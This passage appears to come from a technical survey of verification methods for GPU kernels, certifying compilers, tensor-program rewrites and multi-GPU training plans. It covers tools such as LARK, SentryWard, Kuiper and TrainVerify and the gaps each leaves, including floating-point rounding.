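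The production kernels came from vLLM, SGLang and FlashInfer, which serve language models to users, and from two smaller projects. None went into LARK as published. Many of the changes affected only the form of the code, but nine of the ten kernels had at least one that altered what the code does. Three kernels use 64-bit indices, which the LARK versions read as 32-bit numbers. One vLLM kernel multiplies by weights compressed to 4 bits, and the verified version omits the decompression. The theorems are therefore good evidence that the method works on realistic designs, but most of them do not cover the code that users run.

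LARK rejected the tenth kernel, a softmax from llm.c, a small library for training language models. In simplified form, its last step for a row of C cells is:

```
old = out[min(C-1, k)]
if k < C: out[k] = new value
```

A thread with k ≥ C has no cell of its own, so it reads the last cell of the row, which another thread may be writing at the same time. The agent found a case with threads 0 and 80 of the same block. The thread without a cell discards the value it reads, so the race did no harm at the sizes tested. An agent verified the kernel after a one-line change that moved the read inside the `if`.

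### Where the LARK theorem stops

LARK models memory as unbounded, so its theorem doesn't rule out writes outside the arrays. A consumer therefore needs a separate check of memory bounds, such as KernelArmor's.

LARK also rejects asynchronous copies, the tensor-core instructions of Hopper and Blackwell, atomic operations, 8-bit numbers, and bf16 (a 16-bit format common in training). It rejects blocks with more than one dimension too, so someone would have to rewrite the simple matrix multiplication kernel, which uses 16 × 16 blocks, before LARK could accept it. Koska and colleagues' model covers several of these features, including Hopper's asynchronous multiplication, but its proofs are much longer.

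### Comparing formulas instead of shipping a proof

Other researchers have built tools that automatically check whether a kernel meets its specification. The consumer has to trust the tool's code, as Linux users trust the eBPF verifier, but nobody has to search for a proof.

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, describe Volta, which compares two PTX kernels, one of them a simple reference. It runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers. For a row of two numbers, a plain softmax kernel produces this formula for its first output:

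e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁)

Fast attention kernels use a different method that reads the row once and keeps track of the largest number so far. With M = max(x₀, x₁), the result is:

e^(x₀−M) / (e^(x₀−M) + e^(x₁−M))

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^M turns the second formula into the first. Volta has an algorithm that decides whether such equations hold, and Driscoll and colleagues proved that it always gives an answer for sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials of polynomials.

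Volta runs the threads in only one of their many possible orders. It runs each thread up to the next barrier and records every memory access. If there is no race, any other order gives the same formula. Driscoll and colleagues checked the central lemma behind this claim in the proof assistant Agda. In their evaluation, Volta took less than 3 minutes on every benchmark.

This works only if the number of threads, the array sizes, every branch and every address are known in advance. Volta doesn't support asynchronous producers and consumers, and it compares the kernels block by block. Zhang and colleagues add that its evaluation checked only the first pair of blocks, which is enough only if all the others behave the same way. The reference is also a low-level kernel, so someone has to check that it is correct.

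### One ordering for every schedule

SentryWard, from Wu and colleagues, handles the asynchronous kernels that Volta and LARK exclude. In such a kernel, one warp starts copying data into shared memory and another warp multiplies the data when it arrives. The warps coordinate through a barrier with two counters, one for threads that have not yet reached it and one for data still being copied. When both counters reach zero, the round is complete and the waiting threads continue.

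The data counter can go up as well as down, which makes these barriers easy to misuse. Suppose a warp needs two tiles of 8,192 numbers each and announces them separately. Its own arrival comes with the first announcement, so only the data counter matters from then on:

```
intended order                     possible order
announce tile A      8,192         announce tile A      8,192
announce tile B     16,384         tile A arrives           0  round ends
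tile A arrives       8,192         multiplication starts
tile B arrives           0         announce tile B      8,192
```

In the order on the right, the first copy finishes before the second announcement, so the round ends early and the multiplication can read tile B before its data arrives. A test would expose this only if the first copy were unusually fast.

SentryWard simulates the kernel once and records which counter updates belong to each round. It then searches for an incomplete set of these updates that could happen first and bring both counters to zero, such as the announcement and arrival of tile A. A minimum-cut algorithm finds such a set without trying every combination. Wu and colleagues proved that this check and three simpler ones accept a kernel exactly when its rounds are the same in every schedule. In that case, a single graph shows which events must come before which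 others.

The tool uses this graph to confirm that any two conflicting accesses have a fixed order and that no operation uses memory after the kernel has released it. It then derives a formula for each output, as Volta does, and compares that formula with a PyTorch program. A tiled kernel may add 64 products at a time, so SentryWard writes the index k as 64i + k′ and confirms that the kernel covers every k exactly once.

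Wu and colleagues tested SentryWard on 189 configurations of kernels from 12 libraries and compilers, each with fixed array sizes. It verified 105 of them in a median of 14.9 seconds and flagged 64 for possible faults. It couldn't prove equivalence for two more, and both turned out to contain functional errors. It didn't support 17, all of which had data-dependent control flow, and one exceeded its budget.

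Not all the flagged kernels are faulty in practice. In a kernel from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library, a thread starts an asynchronous read and then signals that the memory can be released, without waiting for the read to finish. The compiler in CUDA 13.2 already inserts the missing wait, so when Wu and colleagues added it to the source, the machine code did not change. A kernel in FlashMLA, a library for attention, had a more serious fault. It passed all 1,534 tests, but when the researchers added a delay at one point, 637 of the tests produced wrong results. Adding a barrier fixed the fault.

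SentryWard assumes that a write becomes visible to every thread as soon as it executes, so it can't detect a missing fence. Each check also covers only one set of array sizes. This limit matters less than it would for LARK because the check takes 15 seconds, so consumers can rerun it on their own machines whenever the sizes change.

### Testing the link between the kernel and the proof

RESOLVE goes further in avoiding a model of GPU concurrency. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues test the finished machine code and prove a theorem only about a simplified version:

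1. A tester runs the kernel several times on each input and delays some memory accesses. If any bit of memory differs between runs, it reports the kernel as nondeterministic.
2. An agent rewrites both the kernel and its PyTorch reference with as little concurrency as possible. RESOLVE accepts each rewrite only if it produces exactly the same bits as the original on every test.
3. Agents translate both rewrites into Kuiper, a language for verified GPU code, and prove that both compute the same function of real numbers. Tests check this translation bit by bit too.

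RESOLVE works on machine code, so it can handle kernels from any compiler. The researchers had a model write optimized kernels for 100 KernelBench tasks. Of these, 15 matched PyTorch bit for bit in the tests and needed no proof. The researchers ran the whole process on 14 others, and it succeeded for 11. The median time was 2.4 hours, and the median input was 5.7 million tokens, a small fraction of what LARK uses. Two failures came from missing features in Kuiper. The third occurred because the kernel approximated an exponential with a polynomial, so it was close to the reference but not equal.

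RESOLVE takes less effort but gives a weaker guarantee, because only tests connect the proof to the kernel that runs. The researchers had an agent plant synchronization errors in kernels, and the tester caught 92 of 143. Of the 51 it missed, 28 were races that never changed the final result, three were in code that never runs, and 20 were inside a single warp, where the tester can't delay one thread relative to another. RESOLVE is therefore useful for finding bugs in a producer's own kernels, but it doesn't give a consumer who distrusts the producer a certificate for the original program.

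### What a proof over the real numbers leaves out

LARK, Volta, SentryWard and the final proof in RESOLVE all treat floating-point values as real numbers. In the earlier example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gave 0 instead of 1 because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart. A kernel that should copy each input x but computes (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 could be proved correct over the real numbers, even though it returns 0 for every x between −4 and 4.

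Large values cause a different problem. The two softmax formulas that Volta proves equal give different results for the row (100, 100). The number e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit float, so the plain version computes infinity divided by infinity and returns NaN. The version that first subtracts the maximum computes e⁰ instead and correctly returns 1/2 for each entry.

A proof over the real numbers can hold even if the kernel loses most of a long sum by keeping it in 16 bits. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 repeatedly never gets past 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back to 2,048. Shah and Shrestha found that 13.8% of the kernels to which their check applied did not keep long sums in 32 bits.

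LARK also can't rule out the most common fault in their audit. Its model has no NaN or positive infinity, so its theorem doesn't cover inputs that contain them. For example, a ReLU kernel that turns NaN into 0 could receive a valid LARK certificate.

### Equality in 32-bit floating point

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) proves equality over 32-bit floats instead. Fixed translators that use no AI model turn a PyTorch program and a CUDA kernel into Lean. An SMT solver then tries to prove that both return the same float for every input, and an AI agent takes over if the solver fails.

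Functions such as the exponential have no standard rounding, so hardware and libraries may return slightly different values. Browne and colleagues treat exp as an unknown function. For the sigmoid, the PyTorch program and the kernel both compute

1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

so they agree whatever exp returns. The theorem applies to real hardware if both programs use the same exp. When GPT-5.6 Terra used CUDA's faster, approximate exponential in one kernel, the proof failed because Lean treated it as a different function.

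The method catches differences that a proof over the reals can't express. Claude Opus 5 wrote a ReLU that replaced y with 0 only if y < 0. Floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, which is not less than 0, so the kernel returned −0 where the specification gives +0. This difference rarely matters. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax had a more important flaw. It found the maximum with `fmaxf`, which ignores NaNs, and the proof failed in all five attempts.

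The Lean proof covers a sequential version of the kernel, and VerCors separately checks the CUDA code for races and invalid accesses. With Opus 5, Browne and colleagues proved equality for all 30 of their KernelBench problems and safety for 23, with 22 passing both. With GPT-5.6 Terra, they proved equality for 18 and safety for 23, with 11 passing both. The consumer has to trust the two translators, the SMT solver and VerCors, so there is no single certificate comparable to LARK's.

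Exact equality also excludes many good kernels. The order of additions is part of the specification, so a kernel that divides a long sum among threads will usually fail. Only 15 of RESOLVE's 100 optimized kernels matched PyTorch bit for bit, which suggests that the requirement is restrictive. The specification's order may also differ from the one in PyTorch's libraries, so a kernel that matches the specification exactly could still differ from PyTorch's output in the last digits.

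A theorem bounding the difference between the computed and exact results would be more useful for fast kernels, but none of these systems proves one. Zhang and colleagues instead test each kernel on a GPU and report the tolerance next to the theorem. It is sensible to test for precision and use proof for races, because a loss of precision often shows up on ordinary inputs, whereas a race may depend on timing that no test reproduces. But the tests need to include extreme values, or they will miss failures such as the softmax of (100, 100).

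## Carrying proofs through compilers for kernels and tensor programs

LARK and KernelArmor take a finished kernel and search for a proof. Part of that search repeats work a compiler has already done. For example, a compiler that removes a bounds check must first establish that the index is in range, but ordinary compilers then discard this fact. A *certifying compiler* keeps such facts and produces a proof along with the code.

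### Touchstone and the first automatic proofs

Necula and Lee (1998), in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, describe Touchstone, which translates a type-safe subset of C into optimized Alpha machine code. It attaches a proof that the code respects its types and stays within its arrays. For a function that adds up an array a of n 4-byte integers, its output looks like this in simplified notation:

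```
      s := 0
      i := 0
L1:   invariant: s is an integer and i ≥ 0
      if i - n ≥ 0 jump to L2
      t := a + 4*i
      i := i + 1
      s := s + Mem[t]
      jump to L1
L2:   return s
```

The source language requires a check that 0 ≤ i < n before each read of a[i], but Touchstone removed it here. The loop's own test guarantees i < n. For the lower bound, Touchstone found that i never decreases inside the loop, so it can't fall below its starting value of 0. It therefore wrote i ≥ 0 into the invariant. The condition for the read becomes:

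(i ≥ 0 and i − n < 0) ⟹ rd(a + 4i)

This follows from the policy's rule that a program may read cell i of an array of length n if 0 ≤ i < n.

The 1996 theorem prover sometimes needed a programmer's help. Touchstone's prover does not, because the compiler removes a check only if a simple arithmetic procedure shows that the check is redundant. The prover only has to prove the arithmetic facts that this procedure can establish.

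Necula and Lee tried Touchstone on eight programs, including image filters, quicksort and a decompression routine. On average, the annotations took up 30% as much space as the machine code, and the proofs took up 2.5 times as much. Compilation used 72% of the total time and theorem proving 22%. The two steps that a consumer has to repeat, generating the condition and checking the proof, used the other 6%. The programs ran about 10% faster than when compiled with the GNU compiler and about 12% slower than with DEC's, although neither compiler checked array bounds.

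Touchstone could not remove every run-time bounds check. The decompression routine and a string search compute their indices from other data structures, and proving those indices safe would require facts about the whole program. Keeping the checks there makes the proof easy but slows the program.

The certifier was also a good tool for debugging the compiler. It caught a large number of compiler errors early, and Necula and Lee found only one that it missed. It can miss an error only if the resulting code is still safe, such as code that returns the wrong integer but does nothing unsafe.

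Special J applied the same idea to Java. Colby and colleagues explain that it stores the proof in an extra section of an ordinary x86 object file, which existing tools can ignore when they link and load the file. A host that checks the proof then discards it and installs the plain machine code. The proofs were 10 to 40% of the code size, far smaller than Touchstone's, perhaps because the Java compiler did not yet remove null-pointer and bounds checks, leaving less to prove.

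### Types as the certificate

A compiler can also ship types instead of proofs. Morrisett, Crary and colleagues, in *TALx86*, describe a typed version of the assembly language for 32-bit Intel processors. Each label in the program lists the types that the registers must have when control arrives there. This loop adds up the numbers from n down to 1, with the counter in register eax and the sum in ebx:

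```
body:  {eax: B4, ebx: B4}
       add ebx, eax
test:  {eax: B4, ebx: B4}
       dec eax
       cmp eax, 0
       jg  body
```

B4 is the type of 4-byte integers. The checker assumes the listed types at each label, follows the instructions, and confirms that the registers have the right types at every jump. Java's stack maps work similarly, but a Java virtual machine checks bytecode and then compiles it, so an error in that compiler can create a security hole. Here the checker works on assembly code, which only an assembler and a linker still have to process.

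Types can describe return addresses too. If a function returns a sum in eax, the type of its return address is "code that expects a B4 in eax". The checker would still accept a version of the function that never copies the sum into eax, because eax holds some integer. Morrisett and colleagues use this example to point out that type safety doesn't make an algorithm correct.

TALx86 also checks array indices at run time. *A Dependently Typed Assembly Language* (Xi and Harper, 2001) added a restricted form of dependent types, which are types that can refer to values. An index can then have the type "integer from 0 to n − 1", so the compiler can leave out the check.

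Later work showed that a large industrial-style compiler can preserve types. Condit, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers*, preserved them through extensive optimizations. *Inferable Object-Oriented Typed Assembly Language* describes a prototype that changed only 2.5% of the code of Bartok, an optimizing C# compiler. The annotations were 17% of the size of the code and data. The prototype inferred complete types for 98% of the benchmark functions, and inference took about 8% of the compilation time.

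These certificates are small because the typing rules are in the checker, not in each program's proof. The consumer therefore has to trust the rules, which can be wrong. League, for example, found a false axiom in Special J.

### Moving a source-level proof to machine code

Certifying compilers handle properties that a tool can prove automatically, such as type safety. Suppose instead that someone has proved by hand that a source program computes the right function. The proof is about the source, but the consumer runs the compiled program. There are several ways to connect the two:

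| Method | What the proof establishes | What the consumer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying compiler | This output obeys a fixed policy | The output and its proof |
| Verified compiler | Every output behaves like its source | The source and its proof, and assurance that the verified compiler made this binary |
| Translation validation | This output behaves like this source | The source and its proof, the output, and evidence that the two agree |
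| Certificate translation | This output meets the source's specification | The output and the translated proof |

The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved correct in Coq. Such a proof covers every program, but developers must repair it whenever they change the compiler. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation in 1998 to avoid this by checking each translation separately. Necula and Lee gave the same reason for certifying Touchstone's outputs, arguing that checking a result is usually easier than proving that the procedure behind it always works.

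Kunz (2009), in *Préservation des Preuves et Transformation de Programmes*, sees two drawbacks in sending consumers a source-level proof along with evidence that the compiler worked correctly. The producer has to reveal the source code, and the evidence can be prohibitively long. *Certificate translation* turns the source-level proof into a proof about the compiled program, so the consumer needs neither the source code nor the evidence about the compiler.

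This is straightforward for a compiler that does not optimize, because the formulas to prove stay almost the same. Optimizations can break a proof even when they are correct. Kunz's first example replaces a register by its known value. The braces contain annotations:

```
original                    optimized
r1 := 1                     r1 := 1
{true}                      {true}
r2 := r1                    r2 := 1
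{r1 = r2}                   {r1 = r2}
```

For the original version, the last step requires a proof of true ⟹ r1 = r1, which is trivial. For the optimized version, it requires a proof of true ⟹ r1 = 1, which is impossible because the condition generator discards every fact that the annotation before the step doesn't mention. The compiler made the change because its analysis had found that r1 is 1. Kunz therefore makes the analysis produce a proof of its result. The translator then replaces the annotation {true} with {r1 = 1}, and the obligation becomes r1 = 1 ⟹ r1 = 1.

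Removing useless code causes a different problem. If no instruction reads x any more, a compiler can delete the assignment x := n. But an annotation may still contain x = n, which can't be proved without the assignment. The translator must therefore remove x from the annotations too.

Kunz also extends the method to Sequoia, a language for parallel programs that divide a task into smaller pieces and pass them down a hierarchy of memories, much as GPU kernels do with matrix tiles. An analysis confirms that the pieces use separate parts of memory, and Kunz studies how to translate certificates when a compiler regroups tasks or the copies between memory levels.

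### Kuiper: kernels written together with their proofs

A programmer can also write a GPU kernel and its proof in the same language, such as *Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026). The programmer writes the code with its specification and loop invariants, and a tool checks the proof before generating ordinary CUDA. Kuiper is a library for F\*, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. F\* passes many of the smaller proof steps to the solver Z3.

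Kuiper's logic resembles the permissions in VerCors. The statement a ↦ v means that the current thread may access array a and that a contains v. This is not enough for host code, which launches kernels on arrays that the CPU cannot read. Martínez and colleagues therefore introduce *located resources*, permissions with a place attached. The statement

on gpu0 (a ↦ v)

lets host code record that an array in the memory of GPU 0 contains v. The host code can hand this permission to a kernel, but it can't use the permission to read the array itself. A thread on that GPU can. Permissions for shared memory can move only between threads of the same block. If a kernel stores a pointer to its shared memory where another block can find it, the other block still has no permission to follow the pointer, and the proof fails.

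For the simple matrix multiplication kernel, the host code begins with permissions for A, B and C on the GPU. Before the launch, a proof step that generates no code divides these permissions so that each thread can read A and B and write one cell of C. The programmer then proves that the thread for row i and column j leaves the correct sum of products in C[i,j]. After the launch, a second proof step, which also generates no code, collects all the cells and establishes that C contains the product AB.

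The largest kernel in the paper multiplies matrices on tensor cores using two levels of tiles. It has eight parameters, including the tile sizes, and one proof covers every combination that meets the stated constraints. The Kuiper version has 2,738 lines and generates 137 lines of CUDA for each combination. It also relies on about 23,000 lines of general libraries and framework code.

A proof with the tile sizes left open suits compilers that, like PyTorch's, time several candidate kernels and keep the fastest, because it covers all the candidates at once. Martínez and colleagues tried 716 combinations, and the best was 9.2 times as fast as the worst. They then compared it with a handwritten CUDA version of the same algorithm and with NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, on matrices of 4,096 × 4,096. The speeds are in trillions of operations per second:

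| GPU | Kuiper | Handwritten | cuBLAS | Kuiper as share of cuBLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3050 | 21.4 | 19.6 | 24.4 | 87% |
| A6000 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 113.2 | 78% |
| A100 | 103.5 | 105.8 | 260.2 | 40% |

The kernel written in Kuiper runs almost as fast as the handwritten version. The gap on the A100 comes from the algorithm, which does not use asynchronous copies into shared memory because Kuiper does not yet support them. The A100 can perform these copies while it calculates. The gap would probably be wider on newer GPUs, whose fast kernels depend even more on asynchronous operations.

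### What Kuiper proves about rounded numbers

Kuiper treats rounding differently from LARK, using a relation x ≈ r, which means that the computer number x stands for the real number r. Addition and multiplication must preserve this relation: if x ≈ r and y ≈ s, then x + y ≈ r + s and x × y ≈ r × s. The specification of a sum says that if the inputs stand for real numbers, the output stands for the exact sum of those real numbers.

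For floating-point numbers, this theorem is weaker than it looks. Martínez and colleagues note that the relation could connect every float to every real number without making the logic unsound, in which case the theorem would allow any output. The guarantee comes from the kernel working for many number types. Its code cannot compare floats or inspect their bits, so it performs the same operations on floats as on integers or exact real numbers. For integers and exact reals the theorem is exact, and a wrong index or a missing term would make it false. The floating-point result is therefore correct apart from rounding error, which the theorem does not bound.

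Kuiper has other gaps. CUDA requires all threads of a block to reach the same barrier instruction, so a program that puts one barrier in the `if` branch and another in the `else` branch is wrong. Kuiper counts how often each thread waits but doesn't check which instruction it waits at. It also doesn't check that all the threads of a warp take part in a tensor-core instruction. The theorems hold only if the kernel finishes, which Kuiper does not prove. NVIDIA has no official formal definition of CUDA, so the model rests on Martínez and colleagues' reading of the documentation. The consumer must also trust F\*, Z3, the tool that generates the CUDA code, and NVIDIA's compiler.

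### One hundred verified kernels from coding agents

These proofs take a lot of work to write by hand, but AI agents can now write them. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) describes how coding agents produced verified Kuiper programs for all 100 tasks in KernelBench's Level 1. The agents wrote almost all of the code and proofs, and every program also passes KernelBench's tests. Some of the theorems are exact, and others use the relation ≈.

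ProofWright had verified safety for 74 kernels at the same level, but functional equivalence for only 14%. But ProofWright received CUDA kernels that another model had already written, while the agents using Kuiper could choose implementations that were easy to prove. The Kuiper result shows that agents can supply a verified kernel for each of these operations, but not that they can verify any fast kernel they are given.

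Martínez and Sorensen also found a weakness in KernelBench's tests, which check softmax on one matrix with 393,216 columns. The weights in each row add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 0.0000025. The test allows an error of 0.0001, which is about 40 times as large. A kernel that never writes half of its outputs passes, and so does one that stores every value one place too far to the right. The tests also reject a correct matrix-vector multiplication kernel because it adds the products in a different order from PyTorch and one result differs by 53.5. Kuiper's specification avoids both mistakes because it requires every output and permits any order of addition.

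Kuiper programs come close to proof-carrying code, but the proof applies to the Kuiper source, not the CUDA code. A consumer who doesn't trust the producer would need the source and would have to rerun F\* and the code generator.

### OptiGPU: starting from a simple program

In Kuiper, programmers prove the final, optimized kernel, including its tiles and nested loops. OptiGPU lets them prove a simple CPU program and then turn it into a GPU kernel one step at a time. The user chooses the steps in a script, and OptiGPU updates the proof after each one (de Castelnau, 2026, *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation*). OptiGPU extends OptiTrust, an earlier system for CPU programs.

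One common step splits a loop in two. Suppose a program squares each number and then adds 1:

```
for i in 0 .. N-1:
    t[i] = x[i] * x[i]
    y[i] = t[i] + 1
```

The proof contains a contract for each round of the loop. Before round i, the program may write to t[i] and y[i], whose contents are unknown. Call this state P. After the round, t[i] is x[i]² and y[i] is x[i]² + 1. Call this state R. When OptiGPU checks the loop, it also works out the state between the two lines, in which t[i] is x[i]² and y[i] is still unknown. Call this Q. To split the loop, it reuses that state:

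```
for i in 0 .. N-1:              from P to Q
    t[i] = x[i] * x[i]
for i in 0 .. N-1:              from Q to R
    y[i] = t[i] + 1
```

The user doesn't have to write either of the new contracts. No iteration of either loop depends on another, so a later step can give each iteration its own thread.

The split would be wrong if the program kept the square in a single variable s instead of the array t, because s would hold only the last square when the second loop started. The second loop's contract would require s to equal x[i]² in every iteration, so the check would fail. OptiGPU rechecks the whole program after each step and rejects it if the transformation was faulty, so the transformations themselves don't have to be trusted. When the automatic update fails on a correct step, the user can supply the missing part of the proof.

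In OptiTrust's example of a longer script, six transformations turn a loop that adds up an array into a program that sums each group of 128 cells in parallel and then adds the partial sums. The proof of the original loop needs only the invariant that the running total is the sum of the first i cells.

OptiGPU's own rules for kernel launches, threads, memory and barriers are axioms. De Castelnau left a formal semantics and a soundness proof to future work, so a false rule could let the checker accept a faulty kernel. The CUDA code generator must also be trusted.

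The evidence so far comes from two programs, a matrix transpose and a parallel sum. OptiGPU handles shared memory and barriers but not tensor cores, atomic operations or asynchronous instructions. The method should save the most work on complicated kernels that use those unsupported features, but nobody has yet shown that the automatic proof updates work for the steps needed to produce them.

### Proving a tensor rewrite for every shape

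Compilers such as torch.compile and XLA, Google's compiler for machine learning, also rewrite programs before generating any threads or loops. At this level a rewrite is an equation between array expressions, so one proof can cover arrays of any size.

Splitting a sum is a simple example. Each cell of a matrix product is a sum of K products. To multiply in tiles, a compiler divides the sum into m blocks of T terms. If f(k) stands for A[i,k]·B[k,j], the rule is:

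f(0) + … + f(mT−1) = S(0) + … + S(m−1),  where S(b) = f(bT) + … + f(bT+T−1)

The proof is by induction on m. When m = 0, both sides are 0. Suppose the rule holds for m blocks. With one more block, the left side gains the terms f(mT) to f(mT+T−1), and the right side gains S(m), the sum of the same terms, so the two sides remain equal.

The proof doesn't depend on f, T or m, so it applies to matrices of every size, whereas Volta and SentryWard have to run again for each set of sizes. The compiler only has to confirm that K = mT. If K is 10 and T is 4, two blocks leave out f(8) and f(9), while three blocks include f(10) and f(11), which lie outside the matrices. A rule for such cases has to treat the extra terms as zeros. The equation also holds only if the numbers aren't rounded.

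Liu, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) built an optimizer from rules of this kind in *Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-Level Scheduling Rewrites*. Programs in their small array language, ATL, are mathematical expressions inside Coq. The programmer chooses a sequence of rewrites, each proved in Coq, so the optimized expression means the same as the original. In 2024 they proved that an algorithm for translating ATL expressions into loops is correct.

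*TensorRight* (2025) automates such proofs for rules from XLA. These rules are meant to work for arrays with any number of dimensions, which an SMT solver can't check directly. TensorRight therefore computes a limit for each rule. If the rule is correct for every number of dimensions up to that limit, it is correct for any number. The solver then has a finite number of cases to check, each covering arrays of arbitrary size. TensorRight proved 115 of 175 rules in full generality. However, its researchers restated the rules in a special language before proving them, so a mistake in the C++ code that applies a rule inside XLA could still go unnoticed.

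### The broken links between PyTorch and the chip

All these proofs need a formal definition of the original program, which PyTorch does not officially provide. *TorchLean* (2026) defines PyTorch-style models in Lean as graphs of operations, and uses the same graph to run a model and to prove theorems about it. It also defines 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in Lean. Such a shared library would be useful to LARK, whose agents help write a new Lean specification for each task. A consumer could review the definition of softmax once and use it for every softmax kernel. Someone still has to establish that an existing PyTorch program and its TorchLean version are the same model, which for now depends on tests or a trusted translator.

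On the way from PyTorch to the GPU, proofs cover some steps but not others:

| Step | Available proof | What the consumer still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch program to formal definition | None | That the definition matches PyTorch |
| Tensor program to faster tensor program | Rewrite rules, from ATL and TensorRight | The compiler's implementation of the rules |
| Tensor operation to kernel | Kuiper, LARK and similar systems | The model of the GPU and, in most cases, that rounding is harmless |
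| Kuiper or OptiGPU program to CUDA | None | The code generator |
| CUDA or Triton to PTX | None | The compiler |
| PTX to machine code | None | NVIDIA's translator |

Even two neighbouring proofs cannot automatically be combined, because ATL's proofs are in Coq, Kuiper's are in F\*, and LARK's are in Lean, each with its own definition of an array and a sum. To combine two of them, someone would have to prove that the definitions agree or restate one theorem in the other system.

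Rounding is a more serious mismatch. Suppose a TorchLean proof shows that a model's score in 32-bit arithmetic is always at least 0.5, and a LARK theorem shows that a kernel computes the same function over the real numbers. The kernel's score could still be 0.4999, because the kernel may round differently from the TorchLean model. The two theorems can't be combined unless someone also bounds the kernel's rounding error.

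A producer can avoid relying on several intermediate steps by comparing the finished kernel directly with the original tensor operation. LARK can prove that a PTX kernel matches the operation no matter which compilers and rewrites produced it, so none of those compilers has to be correct. This is translation validation applied to the whole compilation at once. It leaves only the definition of the PyTorch operation and the step from PTX to machine code unchecked.

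The disadvantage is that LARK needs a new proof for each kernel and each set of sizes, which would be far too much work for a compiler that generates hundreds of candidates for a single multiplication. A proof that does not fix the tile sizes, like the one for Kuiper's tensor-core kernel, is more practical for such a compiler, even though the consumer also has to trust the code generator and NVIDIA's compiler.

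## Proofs about code that runs training across many GPUs

Even if a compiler proved every kernel correct, the code that connects the kernels would still be unproved. In a large training run, Python and C++ programs on the CPUs divide the model and its data among the GPUs, launch kernels, start data transfers between GPUs and update the weights. They also save *checkpoints*, copies of the run's state that allow it to restart after a failure.

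These programs divide the work in three main ways. With *data parallelism*, each GPU has its own copy of the model and processes different training examples, and the GPUs then average their gradients. With *tensor parallelism*, several GPUs share a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. With *pipeline parallelism*, each GPU holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next GPU. Large runs often combine all three.

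### Correct kernels in an incorrect run

Suppose two GPUs split the work of multiplying the row [1, 2] by the column [3, 4]. GPU 0 computes 1·3 = 3, and GPU 1 computes 2·4 = 8. Both kernels are correct, but an all-reduce still has to add their results and give both GPUs the answer, 11. If the host code leaves out the all-reduce, each GPU passes its partial result, which has the right type and shape, to the next layer, and no error appears.

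An all-reduce among the wrong GPUs is just as hard to notice. Suppose GPUs 2 and 3 process a second example, [5, 6], with the same weights. Their partial results are 15 and 24, so their answer should be 39. If all four GPUs join a single all-reduce, every GPU gets 3 + 8 + 15 + 24 = 50, which is wrong for both examples.

Gradients can go wrong in the same way. If two GPUs compute gradients of 2 and 4 for the same weight, data parallelism requires the average, 3. If the program sums them to get 6, it must then divide by 2. If it skips the division, plain gradient descent moves the weight twice as far as intended, and training continues without reporting an error.

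*D3* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports this bug in a company's production models, which used PyTorch's library for recommendation systems. The company first trained each model on, for example, 128 GPUs and later updated it on 64 or 32, which shrank the summed gradients. This made the models less accurate and cost the company revenue. The paper's tool finds such bugs by training the same model on different numbers of GPUs and comparing the predictions.

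That kind of test is difficult for the largest models. No single GPU can train one for comparison, and a small test can miss a bug that appears only at full scale. Rounding also makes correct runs differ slightly, which can hide a real error. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) counts 79 bugs of this kind in three training frameworks. Dividing or transforming an operation incorrectly was involved in 53 of them, communication in 26 and scheduling in 9, with some bugs in more than one category. Developers and users of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training library, needed months of discussion to find the cause of one incorrect scaling factor.

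### What TrainVerify proves

TrainVerify checks an *execution plan*, which lists the computations and data exchanges that all the GPUs perform in one training step. It compares the plan with a version of the model for a single imaginary GPU with unlimited memory. Both are graphs whose nodes are operations and whose edges are tensors. Both include the forward pass and the backward pass, which computes the gradients.

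The tool replaces every number in a tensor with a symbol that stands for an unknown real number. It also needs the plan's *lineage*, a record of how the training framework divided each tensor. If t is a tensor in the one-GPU model and t₁, …, tₙ are its parts in the plan, the two graphs are equivalent if:

for all inputs x: t(x) = combine(t₁(x), …, tₙ(x))

Depending on the lineage, "combine" means adding the parts, joining them end to end, or requiring each to be a full copy of t.

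In the two-GPU example, the one-GPU model computes x₀w₀ + x₁w₁. After the all-reduce, both GPUs hold p₀ + p₁, where p₀ = x₀w₀ and p₁ = x₁w₁. The solver Z3 searches for values that make the two results differ and finds none. Without the all-reduce, GPU 0 holds only x₀w₀, and Z3 could return the counterexample x₀ = w₀ = 0, x₁ = w₁ = 1, for which the one-GPU model computes 1 but GPU 0 holds 0.

Verifying a whole language model at once would produce formulas far too long for a solver, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into stages at tensors with a known lineage. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs match and proves that the outputs match. It can check the stages in parallel because every assumption about an input is the goal of an earlier stage, but the whole proof fails if any stage fails.

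### From small tensors to large ones

A single stage can still contain millions of numbers, so TrainVerify shrinks the tensors but keeps every GPU in the plan. For a matrix multiplication, it keeps at least two terms in each sum, because with only one term the solver could not distinguish a sum from, say, a maximum. Each divided tensor must also stay large enough to give every GPU its share.

The argument that this is enough relies on the regularity of most operations in a language model. Each output cell applies the same function to different input cells, and the positions of those input cells change by a constant amount from one output cell to the next. In one dimension, output cell i reads an input cell at position s·i + c, for some fixed s and c. The proof then has three steps:

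1. If the two graphs agree on output cell 0 for every input, they apply the same function there, apart from the order of its arguments. Each graph uses one function for all its cells, so the functions agree everywhere.
2. If the graphs also agree on cell 1, they read the same positions for i = 0 and i = 1. These two positions determine c and s, as two points determine a line, so the graphs read the same positions for every i.
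3. The same function applied to the same input cells gives the same output, so the graphs agree on tensors of any size.

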